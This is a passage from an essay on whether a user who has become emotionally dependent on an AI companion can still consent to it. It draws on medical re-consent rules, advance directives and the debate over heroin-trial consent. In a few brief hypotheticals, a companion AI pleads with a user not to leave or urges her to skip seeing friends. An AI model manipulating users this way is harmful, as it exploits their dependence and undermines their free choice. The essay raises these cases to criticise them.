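The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that even a careful person cannot evaluate some outcomes in advance. Some experiences teach people things they could not learn any other way. For example, someone who has only seen black and white can learn what red looks like only by seeing it. Some experiences also change what a person cares about most. Paul calls an experience that does both "transformative", and one of her main examples is having a first child. Other parents can tell a woman how tired she will be, but not what loving her own child will be like or what she will want afterwards. So she cannot decide by imagining her life with and without a child and picking the better one. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become.

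Projection bias produces a poor forecast that better information might improve, but Paul makes the more radical claim that no information could fill the gap. Ruth's case looks more like a poor forecast. Nearly every adult has missed somebody badly, so Ruth had some idea of what it is like to panic when someone is absent. She would have found it harder to imagine feeling this about software, or preferring an AI to her friends, but other users could have described both to her.

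Paul writes about people who know that they face a big choice. In *Big Decisions: Opting, Converting, Drifting* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit contrasted such people, who opt for a new life fully aware of what is at stake, with those who drift into one. Someone who drifts takes a series of small steps, each of which seems like carrying on as usual, and recognises only later that they added up to a large change. For example, a man may take a summer job in his uncle's shop and still be there at 50 without ever having decided to become a shopkeeper.

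Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people typically come to rely on AI for emotional support in this way. Someone asks for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague she is writing to. The AI replies sympathetically, and next time she tells it more. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship at work, which begins with a shared task rather than a decision to become friends. They cite an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions, which suggests that many members had not been looking for one. The analysis covers only people who joined the community, so it can't show how often asking for help with an email leads to emotional reliance.

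They also argue that each good experience makes people more likely to turn to an AI next time and less likely to turn to a person. Their main evidence is the 28-day ChatGPT trial run with OpenAI. Among participants told to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3%, and the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. Because these participants were following instructions, the group that could talk about whatever it liked is a better test of whether people drift toward AI without intending to. In that group, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed impersonal topics.

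Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the conversations probably caused these changes. But a change in whom people say they would confide in is much milder than dependence, and the choice of topic had no clear effect on dependence. The trial supports the claim that a few minutes a day with an ordinary assistant can change whom people want to confide in, which few people are likely to consider when they open an account.

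Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys describe the nearest legal idea, "emergent vulnerabilities", in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (in press, 2027). They point out that the law usually protects people whose weakness is already known, such as children, members of groups that suffer discrimination, or consumers making a certain kind of purchase. A user of an AI companion may belong to no such group when she signs up but become vulnerable through the relationship. If the company had screened Ruth on her first day, it would have learned only that she found small talk difficult. Teo and colleagues add that dependence is hard to foresee because it varies from person to person and may appear only over time.

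However, a company can foresee things about its users as a group that none of them can foresee about herself, just as an insurer can estimate how many of its customers will crash this year without knowing which ones. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of heightened attachment, and a company that advertises a growing bond has reason to expect one to grow. So even if Ruth could not have known that she would become dependent, the company could have told her that some people do.

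### Marriage, parenthood and a general warning

Valid consent can't require an accurate forecast, or hardly any important agreement would count. People marry and have children without knowing what either will be like, and almost nobody thinks this makes their consent invalid. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing whether she will get an infection, as long as she knows that she might. Likewise, Ruth did not need to foresee her own dependence, but she did need to know that it was a real possibility and roughly how bad it could be.

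Parenthood is also a poor comparison because a woman who decides to have a baby, though she may be badly informed, is not giving a company permission to influence her. Marriage is closer, since each spouse gives the other permission to do things that would otherwise be wrong. But people who marry know that they are making a commitment meant to change their lives, and they have watched other marriages succeed and fail. Many US states also require a delay between applying to marry and marrying, which Loewenstein and colleagues interpret as a protection against projection bias. Someone who downloads Replika because she wants a partner is in a somewhat similar position, as she has at least chosen the kind of relationship that might change her, whereas Ruth chose 20 minutes a day of conversation practice.

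Shi and colleagues propose that every chatbot provider warn new users that their conversations may come to involve emotional support, and that this may make them less inclined to turn to other people. If projection bias is the problem, though, a general warning will only partly help. Most people can probably guess that they might grow attached to a friendly AI, but they misjudge how attached they will become, and reading that the app may be habit-forming doesn't help them estimate that.

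Teo and colleagues also doubt the value of rules that require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI. These rules are based on the assumption that users act on facts, yet people form strong bonds with chatbots they know are AI. Teo and colleagues would prefer companies to explain how they train their systems and the possible benefits and dangers of using them.

Still, the fall in smoking after 1964 suggests that information about distant harms can change what many people do. Vivid information may work better than general statements. Loewenstein and colleagues describe research in which healthy people predicted how good life with a serious illness would be. When researchers got them to think carefully about how people adapt, their predictions sometimes moved closer to what patients reported. A new user might therefore learn more from the story of someone who began with 20 minutes a day and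 now panics during outages than from a general warning about attachment. She would also need to know how common such cases are, and nobody yet has a reliable figure. Most users will never see this information if the company puts it in its terms of service.

Shi and colleagues also want the AI to notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support. This would give people who drift into it a moment to choose. But drifting is gradual, and there may be no particular message at which help with an email becomes comfort. If the notice appeared often enough to catch every such change, people would soon learn to ignore it.

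Suppose a company gave Ruth an excellent warning, and she read it and signed up anyway. She would have accepted the risk of becoming dependent, as a surgical patient accepts the risk of infection. But the patient has not agreed to let the surgeon operate with dirty hands. The company also controls part of Ruth's risk, which Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests depends partly on how relationship-seeking the AI is. If the company makes the AI more relationship-seeking after she joins, she runs a greater risk than the warning described.

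## How does medicine treat consent that has to last for years?

Medical researchers also have to decide whether an old agreement covers a new risk. A woman who gave blood to a research project 20 years ago may learn that scientists now want to sequence her whole genome from the sample, a use she never considered when she signed the form. Medicine has therefore developed rules about when to ask for consent again, and has some evidence about how people respond.

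### From a signature to a conversation

Doctors can treat consent as an event or as a process, as Lidz, Appelbaum and Meisel explained in *Two models of implementing informed consent* (1988). In the event model, a doctor obtains consent once for each course of treatment and covers everything the law requires on that occasion. In the process model, which Lidz and colleagues favoured, the doctor informs the patient as part of their usual conversation during diagnosis and treatment.

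When someone consents to long-term drug treatment for arthritis, much of the information she needs doesn't exist yet. She can't know whether the drug will work for her, which side effects she will get, or whether a better drug will appear in three years.

Long studies have the same difficulty. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* (Wallace, Gourna and colleagues, 2015) reviews the policies and evidence on re-consent, which means asking people who have already consented to decide again. Studies that follow people for decades usually rely on "broad consent", in which participants agree to unspecified future research and let a committee decide what is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues argue that some changes are large enough that participants should still decide for themselves.

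The process model has its own weakness, because when consent is spread over years of conversation, it can be hard to tell when a person gave it or whether she ever did. Research ethics therefore combines the two models. Participants usually sign a form at the start, and researchers go back to them on certain occasions. Ruth and her AI talk for three hours a day, far more than most patients talk to their doctors, but none of that conversation has to be about what she has agreed to.

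### When researchers must ask again

The firmest rules, such as the 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), require researchers to renew consent if a study's conditions or procedures change substantially, or if new information, such as a newly found risk, could affect people's willingness to continue.

US regulations are looser. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, points out in *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020) that they never use the term "re-consent". The regulations provide for researchers to tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. An ethics committee decides whether the findings call for a new consent form, a short addendum or a conversation. In the European Union, ethics committees must approve substantial changes to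 a clinical trial, but the regulation doesn't specify when participants must consent again.

*Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health, gives examples of changes that may matter to people in a study. These include new risks, a known risk that proves more common than expected, a smaller expected benefit, a new alternative treatment, and a change of lead researcher. By this standard, a company that replaced the model behind a companion app would at least have to consider telling its users, whatever its terms of service allow.

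The US health department, HHS, suggests checking that people still want to take part in a study if a long time has passed between their consent and the start of the study. It also says that reaffirming consent periodically is "often a good idea" in long or complex studies, though this advice is not binding.

The CIOMS guidelines go further and say that in long studies, researchers should confirm at set intervals that each participant is willing to stay, even if nothing about the study has changed. In its comment on the draft, *Revision of CIOMS 2002 International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research* (2016), the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP) asked what interval would be appropriate, but the final guidelines don't specify one.

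Changes in the participant can also be a reason to ask for consent again. According to HHS, when a child in a continuing study comes of age, researchers should normally obtain her own consent, because her parents' permission is no longer enough. If an adult who was too ill to decide recovers, researchers need her consent, not her representative's, for anything further. The University of Kentucky (2025) lists concerns about a participant's capacity to consent among its reasons for asking again. These rules all concern competence, and none covers a competent adult who has come to need what she signed up for.

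### What happens when researchers ask

Wallace and colleagues collected results from projects that had asked participants to permit something new.

| Project | New use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Changes in Thought, US | Sharing data through a federal database | 1,159 of 1,340 agreed (86%) and 152 declined (11%) |
| Cognitive Function and Ageing Study, UK | Uses the original consent had not adequately explained | 197 of 224 agreed (88%), some through a representative |
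| Prostate cancer project, UK (one site) | Research on any disease, not only cancer | 269 of 313 agreed (86%) and 44 declined |
| MONICA, international | Genetic research on stored blood | Of 1,409 people, 93% agreed to academic research and 91% to commercial research |
| HUNT 2, Norway | Adding research on how genes function | 1,185 of 61,426 withdrew (1.9%) |

The Norwegian figure, which looks the most favourable, counts only people who withdrew, so anyone who never opened the letter presumably stayed in. The US project recorded whether each person agreed or declined, and 11% declined. Counting silence as staying may explain some of the gap, although the two projects also asked people for different things.

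Wallace and colleagues point out that people may have agreed because the new use didn't worry them, or because the researchers had asked. Being asked might please someone or make refusing feel rude. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence can't separate these explanations. Researchers could learn more by asking a randomly chosen group for permission, only informing the others, and having an outsider ask both groups what they think of the new use.

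Ninety percent of the US participants thought it important that the researchers had asked them. Forty percent disagreed with an opt-out system, and 67% disagreed with simply being notified. Many people who were willing to share their data would therefore have objected if the researchers had gone ahead without asking, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that asking was unnecessary.

It also doesn't show that people carefully endorsed the new use. This would be even harder to judge with an AI companion, because Ruth might say yes mainly out of affection for the AI that asked her.

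### What participants think of being asked

Repeated requests can also cause "consent fatigue", in which people find them annoying or distressing. The evidence is mixed. Wallace and colleagues cite a survey of cancer patients in which 58% called re-consent a waste of time and money, but 51.7% said being asked would make them feel respected and involved, so at least some must have held both views.

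*A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* (Dixon-Woods, Kocman and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 24 members of Generation Scotland, which stores samples and data from more than 30,000 volunteers. Twenty-two remembered few details of what they had agreed to. Eleven had forgotten that the project later asked for their consent to send samples and data abroad. They were still confident that the original process had been sound, reasoning that they would not have signed otherwise.

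They did remember a kind of bargain. They had given their samples for the public good, and they expected researchers to respect that purpose. They wanted researchers to come back to them if a new project broke the bargain or seemed risky.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues explored this by asking 24 people about invented proposals for using a heart disease biobank. One was to check participants' data against police records, to see whether a family history of crime predicted how heart disease progressed. Seventeen thought this risky enough to require new consent. Only four said the same of a study of diet and educational achievement, though others thought it fell outside what they had agreed to. People disagreed about every proposal. Some did not object to a commercial company using the samples but still wanted the researchers to ask first.

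These were long-term volunteers, and only about a quarter of those invited took part, so other people may be less trusting. But their reasoning fits Ruth's case. She has probably forgotten the terms of service, yet she knows she joined to practise conversation. She might react to being told to skip a visit to her friends much as the volunteers reacted to the police records.

### Dynamic consent

Dynamic consent is a system that lets research participants review and change their consent at any time. In *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research*, Prinsen (2024) explains that participants use an online platform to follow what happens to their samples and data. When researchers want to do something new, they send a request, and each participant can agree, refuse or withdraw. Participants who don't want to make all these decisions can leave them to the researchers.

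Prinsen argues that the system supports trust because participants can stay to reward researchers who behave well and leave to punish those who don't. This works only if participants lose little by leaving. A volunteer who withdraws from a biobank usually loses nothing she relies on. If Ruth closed her account to punish the company, she would hurt herself far more than the company.

Most of the evidence on dynamic consent comes from projects that adopted it, such as CHRIS, a health study in northern Italy that has used it since 2011. These projects show that a large study can run such a system for years. Researchers would need to randomly assign participants to dynamic consent or a paper form to find out whether people make better decisions with dynamic consent.

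Dixon-Woods and colleagues also warn that if people must consent to every new study, they have to police their own consent, and may face too much information and too many choices. Their interviewees suggested a simpler system in which people would choose from a menu of permissions at the start, like a donor card on which someone can offer their heart and liver but not their eyes. After that, a committee that included participants would watch for projects that needed new consent.

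Wallace and colleagues add that only some participants will use an online system, and that it may not suit those who see research as a shared effort and prefer to leave decisions to others. The people who ignore it may also be the ones who most need to reconsider their consent. Even if Ruth could change her settings at any time, she might not open the settings page once in eight months.

### When an earlier decision outranks a later one

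In all these cases, a participant who changes her mind can leave. But doctors sometimes follow a person's earlier decision over what she wants now. In an advance directive, a competent person sets out how doctors should treat her if she later becomes unable to decide. *Navigating ethical challenges of conducting randomized clinical trials on COVID-19* (Kaye, 2022) describes a version for research, in which someone agrees to join a future study in case she is too ill to consent by then. Researchers have mainly used it for progressive diseases such as dementia.

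The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of such decisions in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy, painting and leafing through mystery novels. He imagined that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Dworkin argued that respecting her autonomy would mean following the document, even though she now enjoyed her life.

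He called this "precedent autonomy". He argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, and that Margo's earlier decision still stood because she had lost that ability. He put her "critical" interest in having the kind of life she thought good ahead of her "experiential" interest in pleasant days.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this neglects the patient doctors are now treating. Many people have no overall plan for their lives that later doctors could honour. A healthy person may also know very little about what living with dementia is like, and nobody checks that she is well informed before she signs a directive. Dresser also questioned whether a patient with severe dementia is still, in the relevant sense, the person who signed.

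Her point about ignorance is especially strong, given the evidence that healthy people misjudge life with a serious illness. That point is also a reason not to give much weight to what Ruth accepted on her first day.

In psychiatry, some patients precommit to treatment through "Ulysses contracts", named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder may, while well, instruct doctors to treat her during a future manic episode even if she then refuses. Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the UK, and 82% of the 565 who gave their reasons endorsed such directives. Most explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. One danger is that doctors may mistake an ordinary change of mind for illness.

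These cases offer the company little support. Margo and the psychiatric patient each foresaw a particular condition, left instructions for it, and then lost the ability to decide. Ruth accepted terms that did not mention dependence, and she is still competent. On Dworkin's account, a competent person's new decision replaces her old one. Doctors also enforce a Ulysses contract for the patient's benefit, whereas the company would be holding Ruth to her first agreement for its own benefit.

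Precommitment would be more useful to Ruth as a protection against the company. On her first day she could have limited herself to 30 minutes a day and made the limit slow to remove. But because she is competent, a limit she could never remove would be hard to justify.

### What carries over to an AI companion

Research ethicists look closely at anything that makes it harder to leave a study. HHS recommends paying participants in long studies as they go along, because holding the money until the end could keep people in a study they want to leave. If a delayed payment can make staying less voluntary, so can the prospect of panic at leaving an AI companion. A companion that pleads with the user not to go makes leaving even harder.

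Who asks for consent also matters. HHS warns that patients may feel obliged to join a study if their own doctor is running it. In such cases, the CIOMS guidelines recommend that a neutral person, such as a research nurse, obtain consent. By the same reasoning, the AI is a poor choice to ask Ruth whether she still consents, because she depends on it.

Research participants rarely come to need the study itself, though some do, such as people with medical implants and people in trials of prescribed heroin for heroin addiction. Under research guidelines, researchers should plan for what will happen to these participants when the study ends. Ruth's relationship with her AI has no planned end, and the company earns more the longer she stays.

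The company's best comparison is with broad consent, in which biobank volunteers agree to unspecified research. Most volunteers seem content with that, and Ruth similarly agreed to conversations that nobody could specify in advance. But broad consent comes with a committee that reviews new uses, which the Scottish volunteers thought essential. No ethics committee oversees a companion app, so the company itself decides whether a change is important enough to mention.

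Consent may also have to do less to protect people when other safeguards are strong. *Governing Ethical Tensions in Youth Digital Mental Health Research* (Ørjasæter, Rennick-Egglestone et al., 2026) describes a Norwegian study that collects recovery stories from people aged 16 to 30. The researchers limited consent to the first phase and told participants they might come back to ask about new uses. During the ethics review, they also changed their legal basis for processing the data from consent to the public interest, partly because they thought institutional safeguards were more suitable than individual consent alone.

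Doctors need a patient's consent as treatment continues, even though the treatment is for her own benefit. Ruth's use of the app for her own benefit therefore doesn't, by itself, make her continuing consent unnecessary. The company could fairly object to applying every research rule to companion apps, because medical research exposes people to risks largely for the benefit of others and has a history of terrible abuses, while Ruth is a customer using a product for herself.

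Research rules deal mainly with changes to the study. When they cover changes in the participant, the cause is usually age or illness. The most important difference in Ruth's case is that she has changed partly because of the product itself. If a research participant can no longer decide, researchers can turn to a representative, but Ruth understands her situation and can still make decisions. Nobody else has the authority to consent for her, so there is valid consent only if she can give it while she is dependent.

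## Can a dependent person still give valid consent?

Doctors in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada and several other countries have run trials prescribing heroin to people who are addicted to it and for whom other treatments have failed. Participants must first consent to receive the drug they are addicted to. Bioethicists have argued since 2002 about whether such consent can be valid. Their debate resembles Ruth's case because both concern an adult who understands an offer but may be unable to refuse it.

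If nobody addicted to heroin can consent to receiving it, doctors may have to withhold an effective treatment. Krieger (2026), in *An ethical defense of safer supply*, cites a 2012 review of the randomised trials, which found that supervised heroin compared favourably with methadone for keeping people in treatment, reducing their use of street drugs and cutting crime.

### Whether people with an addiction can refuse

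The philosopher Louis Charland started the debate with *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002). He argued that compulsion is inherent to addiction, so someone addicted to heroin cannot refuse an offer of it. He also thought that addiction changes the person's values, so she gives too much weight to the drug's benefits. According to *Shades of grey*, an article on capacity and alcohol-related brain damage, Charland believed that these "pathological values" affect her decisions whatever state she is in at the time.

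Doctors normally presume that an adult is competent unless there is evidence otherwise. For heroin trials, Charland would presume that a participant is not competent until someone shows that she is. He did not want to ban the trials, and suggested that a representative might consent for her if the risks were low and the benefits high.

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in *Addiction and autonomy* (2006) that the desire for heroin is a strong but ordinary appetite, like the desire for food or sex. They argued that a person's choice to take heroin would fail to be autonomous only if the desire were irresistible, and that it is not. Many people give up heroin without help, and others stop because they are short of money, afraid of arrest or about to become parents. In later work they added that most people with a drug habit quit by 35. They also suspected that people say they take drugs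 against their will because admitting that they enjoy it would invite contempt.

In *Pleasure and Addiction*, Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013) compared this view with what 69 people with addictions said in interviews. The interviewees talked openly about pleasure, which makes it less likely that shame had shaped everything they said. They usually valued the pleasure but not the addicted life. One said, "If I could use successfully I would." Over the years the pleasure tended to fade, and they increasingly resented what drugs were doing to the rest of their lives.

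The philosopher Edmund Henden points out in *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice* (2013) that Charland and his critics also had different people in mind. Foddy and Savulescu described people who hold down jobs and bring up children, while heroin trials are for people who have repeatedly failed in treatment. Of the 27 people who received heroin in a trial in Geneva, 22 had severe depression and 18 had attempted suicide. That many other people quit unaided is weak evidence of what these 27 could do.

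If Ruth is addicted, Charland's view implies that nobody should rely on her "yes" in month eight until someone has shown that she can weigh the AI's benefits and risks. Foddy and Savulescu would consider her "yes" valid as long as she is thinking clearly, because they would treat a strong desire for the AI like any other strong desire.

But one of their arguments does not apply to every offer the company might make. They held that a heroin trial does not coerce anyone, because a person who declines can carry on as before. If the company tells Ruth to accept new terms or lose her companion, she can't decline and carry on as before.

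### A test of decision-making capacity

Charland (2020) complained of a "puzzling lack of clinical research" on the capacity of people with addictions to make decisions. One of the few studies, *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* (Morán-Sánchez, Luna and colleagues, 2016), tested 52 people in Spain in treatment for problems with alcohol or drugs such as cannabis and cocaine, and 50 patients with mild medical conditions such as high blood pressure.

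Each person read a consent form for an imaginary trial of a headache drug. The researchers then questioned her to assess whether she understood the information, appreciated how it applied to her, could reason with it and could state a choice. They judged that 67% of the addicted group had the capacity to consent, compared with 84% of the others.

Morán-Sánchez and colleagues treat this difference as not statistically significant, and conclude that we should presume that people with addictions are competent unless they are intoxicated, in withdrawal or seriously impaired in their thinking. But the difference was borderline significant, and the study was too small to rule out a real one. Even if the difference is real, addiction may not be the cause, because only 9% of the addicted group had a university degree, compared with 40% of the other patients.

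The study shows that a diagnosis is a poor guide to capacity, since two thirds of the addicted group had capacity and about one in six of the others did not. But it doesn't test Charland's claim, because none of the participants had a heroin disorder and the decision was about a headache pill that nobody craved. Ruth may likewise be able to choose a mortgage, but that doesn't show that she can weigh a suggestion from the companion she depends on.

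### When she answers, and what she chooses between

In *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* (2015), Levy defends the validity of consent to heroin trials without denying that addiction impairs autonomy. He argues that people with addictions choose against their genuine preferences only in circumstances with certain features, and that the trials have none of those features.

Levy's explanation, set out in earlier work, starts from the way people value a reward more as it gets closer. On Monday, a man judges it best not to drink on Friday. On Friday, with the bottle in front of him, he judges it best to drink, and by Saturday he regrets it. Levy thinks that addiction makes these shifts of judgment regular and hard to control, so the man cannot carry out his plans. Someone in a clinic deciding on a treatment that starts in a few weeks is more like the man on Monday.

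This fits the behavior of the heroin patients described earlier, who valued a future dose more when that day's dose was still to come. Levy's view also implies fairly clearly that Ruth's "yes" is worth little if she gives it during an outage, or at eleven at night in the middle of a conversation. It could be valid if she gives it on a quiet Sunday morning and it concerns what the AI may do next month. But Ruth carries the AI in her pocket, so she may have few hours away from it.

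Levy's account is also less protective than it first seems. He thought that someone who always or usually prefers to take the drug, without such shifts in preference, does not have impaired autonomy. If Ruth says every morning and every night that she prefers the AI to her friends, Levy's account gives no reason to doubt her autonomy.

Krieger thinks Charland is wrong to say that people with addictions lack stable values, because they still value their health, their lives and their freedom from pain. But Krieger also thinks Charland's critics, Foddy and Savulescu, ignore how unreliable an addicted person's control is. Krieger argues that addiction weakens a person's ability to choose between using and not using, but not her ability to choose between two sources of the same drug. Someone addicted to heroin has no compulsion to pick a small bag of strong heroin over a larger, weaker bag with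 the same total effect. She can therefore sensibly choose a clean prescription over street heroin.

Timing still matters, because she might choose a small amount now over a much larger amount tomorrow. Krieger therefore recommends scheduling the request for consent around the person's drug use, so that she is neither severely intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal.

This distinction is useful for AI companions. If the company offers Ruth only the whole package, she must choose between the AI and no AI, the choice that dependence distorts most. If it instead offered her the same companion with or without sales pitches, her need for the AI would not favour either version. If she then picked the one with sales pitches because it was cheaper, that would be decent evidence that she consented to them.

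However, Krieger defends prescribing heroin only as a last resort, after a diagnosis, and by a doctor who must act in the patient's interest. A company that profits from Ruth's subscription is in a different position.

### Having an acceptable alternative

Henden argued in 2013 that a person can be unable to refuse something and still agree to it voluntarily, so the dispute about irresistible desires addresses the wrong question. He imagines someone offered a job so attractive that she literally cannot turn it down. If she accepts it for the pay and prestige, she does so voluntarily. By contrast, a robbery victim may hand over her money involuntarily even if she could have resisted.

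He borrows the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti's definition, under which a person's choice is involuntary if she makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. An option is unacceptable if it would leave her so badly off that nobody could reasonably expect her to put up with it. Her choice is voluntary if she prefers one acceptable option to another, or if she likes one option so much that she would choose it whatever the alternatives were. The definition depends on what she believes, so a woman who gives her purse to a man with a gun acts involuntarily even if the robbery turns out to be a prank.

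Henden considers three options for someone who receives an invitation to a heroin trial:

1. She can join the trial and receive free, legal heroin.
2. She can decline and keep buying heroin on the street.
3. She can stop taking heroin.

After years of crime, illness and danger, a person addicted to heroin may feel she cannot go on buying it on the street. She probably can stop, but she may not believe it, especially if she has tried and failed before. Depression and anxiety, which are common among people who seek treatment for heroin addiction, also lower people's confidence in what they can do. Someone who is sure she will fail can hardly form a serious intention to try.

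That leaves the trial as her only option. If she joins for that reason, her consent is involuntary, unless the trial appeals to her so much that she would have joined even with other options. Henden doubts that it appeals to her that much, because only a third of the people in a Swiss trial took up the heroin programme when they had the choice.

This last step is weak because the people who declined tell us little about those who joined, who may have been the ones who liked the idea most. The same figure suggests that many people with a heroin addiction can turn down free heroin, which supports Foddy and Savulescu. In *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, Henden and Bærøe (2015) acknowledge that the reasoning is hypothetical, since they have no evidence about how people actually make this decision.

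Ruth has similar options. She can continue with the AI on the company's terms, look for comfort elsewhere, or do without. If she says yes because she thinks that nobody else would have time for her and that she could not stand the panic of stopping, her consent is involuntary by Henden's definition, whether or not she is addicted. This is true even if projection bias has led her to overestimate the panic. But if she would choose the AI anyway because she loves talking to it, her consent is voluntary.

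Henden also thinks that some people could become able to consent if others strengthened their confidence and told them more about their options. Ruth, for example, might try a week without the AI, with a friend she could ring at any hour. If she coped and then chose to go back to it, there would be more reason to treat her consent as valid than there is now.

Uusitalo and Broers objected that Henden's definition of voluntary choice is too demanding for medicine. They described a woman with cancer who can either die in a month or join a trial of a drug that has unpleasant side effects but would give her a couple more months. On Henden's account, they argued, she cannot consent voluntarily. Henden replied in *Addiction, Voluntary Choice, and Informed Consent* (2016) that dying in a month might be acceptable to her, in which case she can consent voluntarily. But he accepted that a patient who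 chooses euthanasia only because the alternative is a slow and extremely painful death chooses it involuntarily.

The reply doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a man with gangrene agrees to have his leg amputated because he will die otherwise. By Henden's definition his agreement is involuntary, yet the surgeon who operates does not wrong him. So the lack of an acceptable alternative doesn't always make consent invalid.

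It also seems to matter who removed the alternatives and who benefits. The surgeon did not cause the gangrene, and he operates for the patient's sake. If he had infected the leg to sell the operation, nobody would let him rely on the patient's signature. An AI company is somewhere between these two cases. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that the company's design choices affect how much people want AI companionship, but the company didn't cause Ruth's difficulty with small talk, and she gets some benefit from the product.

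### The willing addict

Now suppose fear has nothing to do with Ruth's answer. She could leave without much distress, but she is happy with the AI and wants to keep it. Of the views above, only Charland's would give much reason to doubt her.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished two kinds of addict by their desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wants not to be moved by that desire. A willing addict is glad to want the drug and would try to restore the addiction if it weakened. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug whether or not he endorsed the desire, but that he still takes it of his own free will. Philosophers have commonly gone further and treated him as fully autonomous.

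In *Addiction and autonomy*, Henden (2023) accepts that many severely addicted people are willing addicts, at least for a time, but argues that addiction can impair their autonomy by shaping what they value.

He first notes that many people take drugs to manage their emotions. When the effect wears off, the bad feelings return, often worse than before, so they take more. He calls this emotional dysregulation, because their method of controlling their feelings ends up defeating its purpose. Drugs come to dominate what they notice, look forward to and worry about. Friends and hobbies lose their emotional pull, and over time people stop valuing them. A person in this state may sincerely judge that a life with drugs is best, but she did not direct the process that led her to this judgment.

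Frankfurt tests only whether a person's desires fit together now, whereas Henden also considers how they came to fit. He supports this with a familiar thought experiment about two people who have exactly the same values, one through a normal upbringing and the other through brainwashing. Most of us think the brainwashed person is less autonomous, even though their present desires are the same.

Henden also interviewed a man he calls John, who left rehab for the first time at 50. John's employer had warned him that he would lose his job if he kept drinking, and his doctor had warned that he might die. He understood both warnings, but they seemed "dim, distant, blurry", while life without alcohol was almost unimaginable. He bought a litre of vodka. Months later, after he had lost his job and, for a time, the use of his legs, he tried giving up drinking. When Henden spoke to him, he had not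 had a drink for 11 years and found life much better without alcohol.

John had all the relevant information, but he seems to have lacked appreciation, the ability to grasp what the information meant for his own life. Doctors count appreciation as part of the capacity to consent. Henden concludes that emotional dysregulation may reduce this capacity in some circumstances, though he limits his argument to severe addiction and accepts that cases vary.

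We can't tell from one man's story how common this is. John has also recovered, and people who are still content with a life of drinking might describe it differently. There is also no good evidence yet that AI companions produce the same spiral. Kirk and colleagues found no sign of one in a month-long comparison of friendly and cold AIs.

On Henden's view, then, whether Ruth's consent is autonomous depends on why she prefers the AI. If using it has made her worse at calming herself, and her friends have lost their appeal as a result, her sincere "yes" may not be fully autonomous. But if the AI simply comforts her better than anything else she has found, her preference may be as much her own as anyone's. It would help to know whether she can still vividly imagine a good evening with her friends, or whether the prospect is now as dim to her as the doctor's warning was to John.

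### Is emotional dependence on an AI an addiction?

The heroin debate applies most directly to Ruth if she is addicted, but psychiatrists have no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. As *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* explains, the main American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, recognises both gambling and gaming disorders.

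In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, the clinicians Treuer and Incze (2026) argue that intense relationships with chatbots fit the framework of behavioral addiction. They add that such use could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis, but they base this on early clinical observations.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* that frequent or habitual use is not enough to call a behavior addictive. They also require convincing evidence of harm, impaired control, distress and difficulty in functioning, which they say research on chatbots has not provided. They fear that the label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

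The questionnaires can't settle the dispute. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, more than half of them on students. They found that researchers often use "addiction", "dependence" and "overreliance" interchangeably. Most of the scales take their criteria from other addictions, and one study included seven items from a scale for fast food addiction. Researchers who use these scales tend to assume that problematic AI use has the same structure as other addictions instead of testing whether it does.

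Some of the criteria for addiction also fit ordinary affection. *Frictionless Love* (2026) uses a language model to look for six signs of addiction in Reddit posts about AI companions. One is using the companion to regulate one's emotions, for example by seeking comfort. Calling your mother for comfort after a bad day would also meet that criterion. One sign does not make an addiction, but someone newly in love might show several, such as constant thoughts of the other person, neglected work and misery when they are apart. We don't usually consider such a person ill or unable to consent to marriage.

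Being attached to something is different from being unable to stop, though. The relapse posts that Zhu and colleagues studied suggest that some users have impaired control. Most dependent users have not given comparable evidence, and Ruth has never tried to cut down.

Much of the case against relying on a dependent user's consent applies even if she has no diagnosis. Charland's and Levy's arguments apply only if her control is impaired. Henden's 2013 argument applies to anyone who agrees because she sees no acceptable alternative, including someone who is merely dependent. His 2023 argument applies only to someone in a particular kind of emotional spiral, but she could show signs of that before a psychiatrist would diagnose her. A rule that protected only users with a diagnosis would leave out many people whose consent is in doubt.

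### Overriding adults or accepting a "yes" that dependence produced

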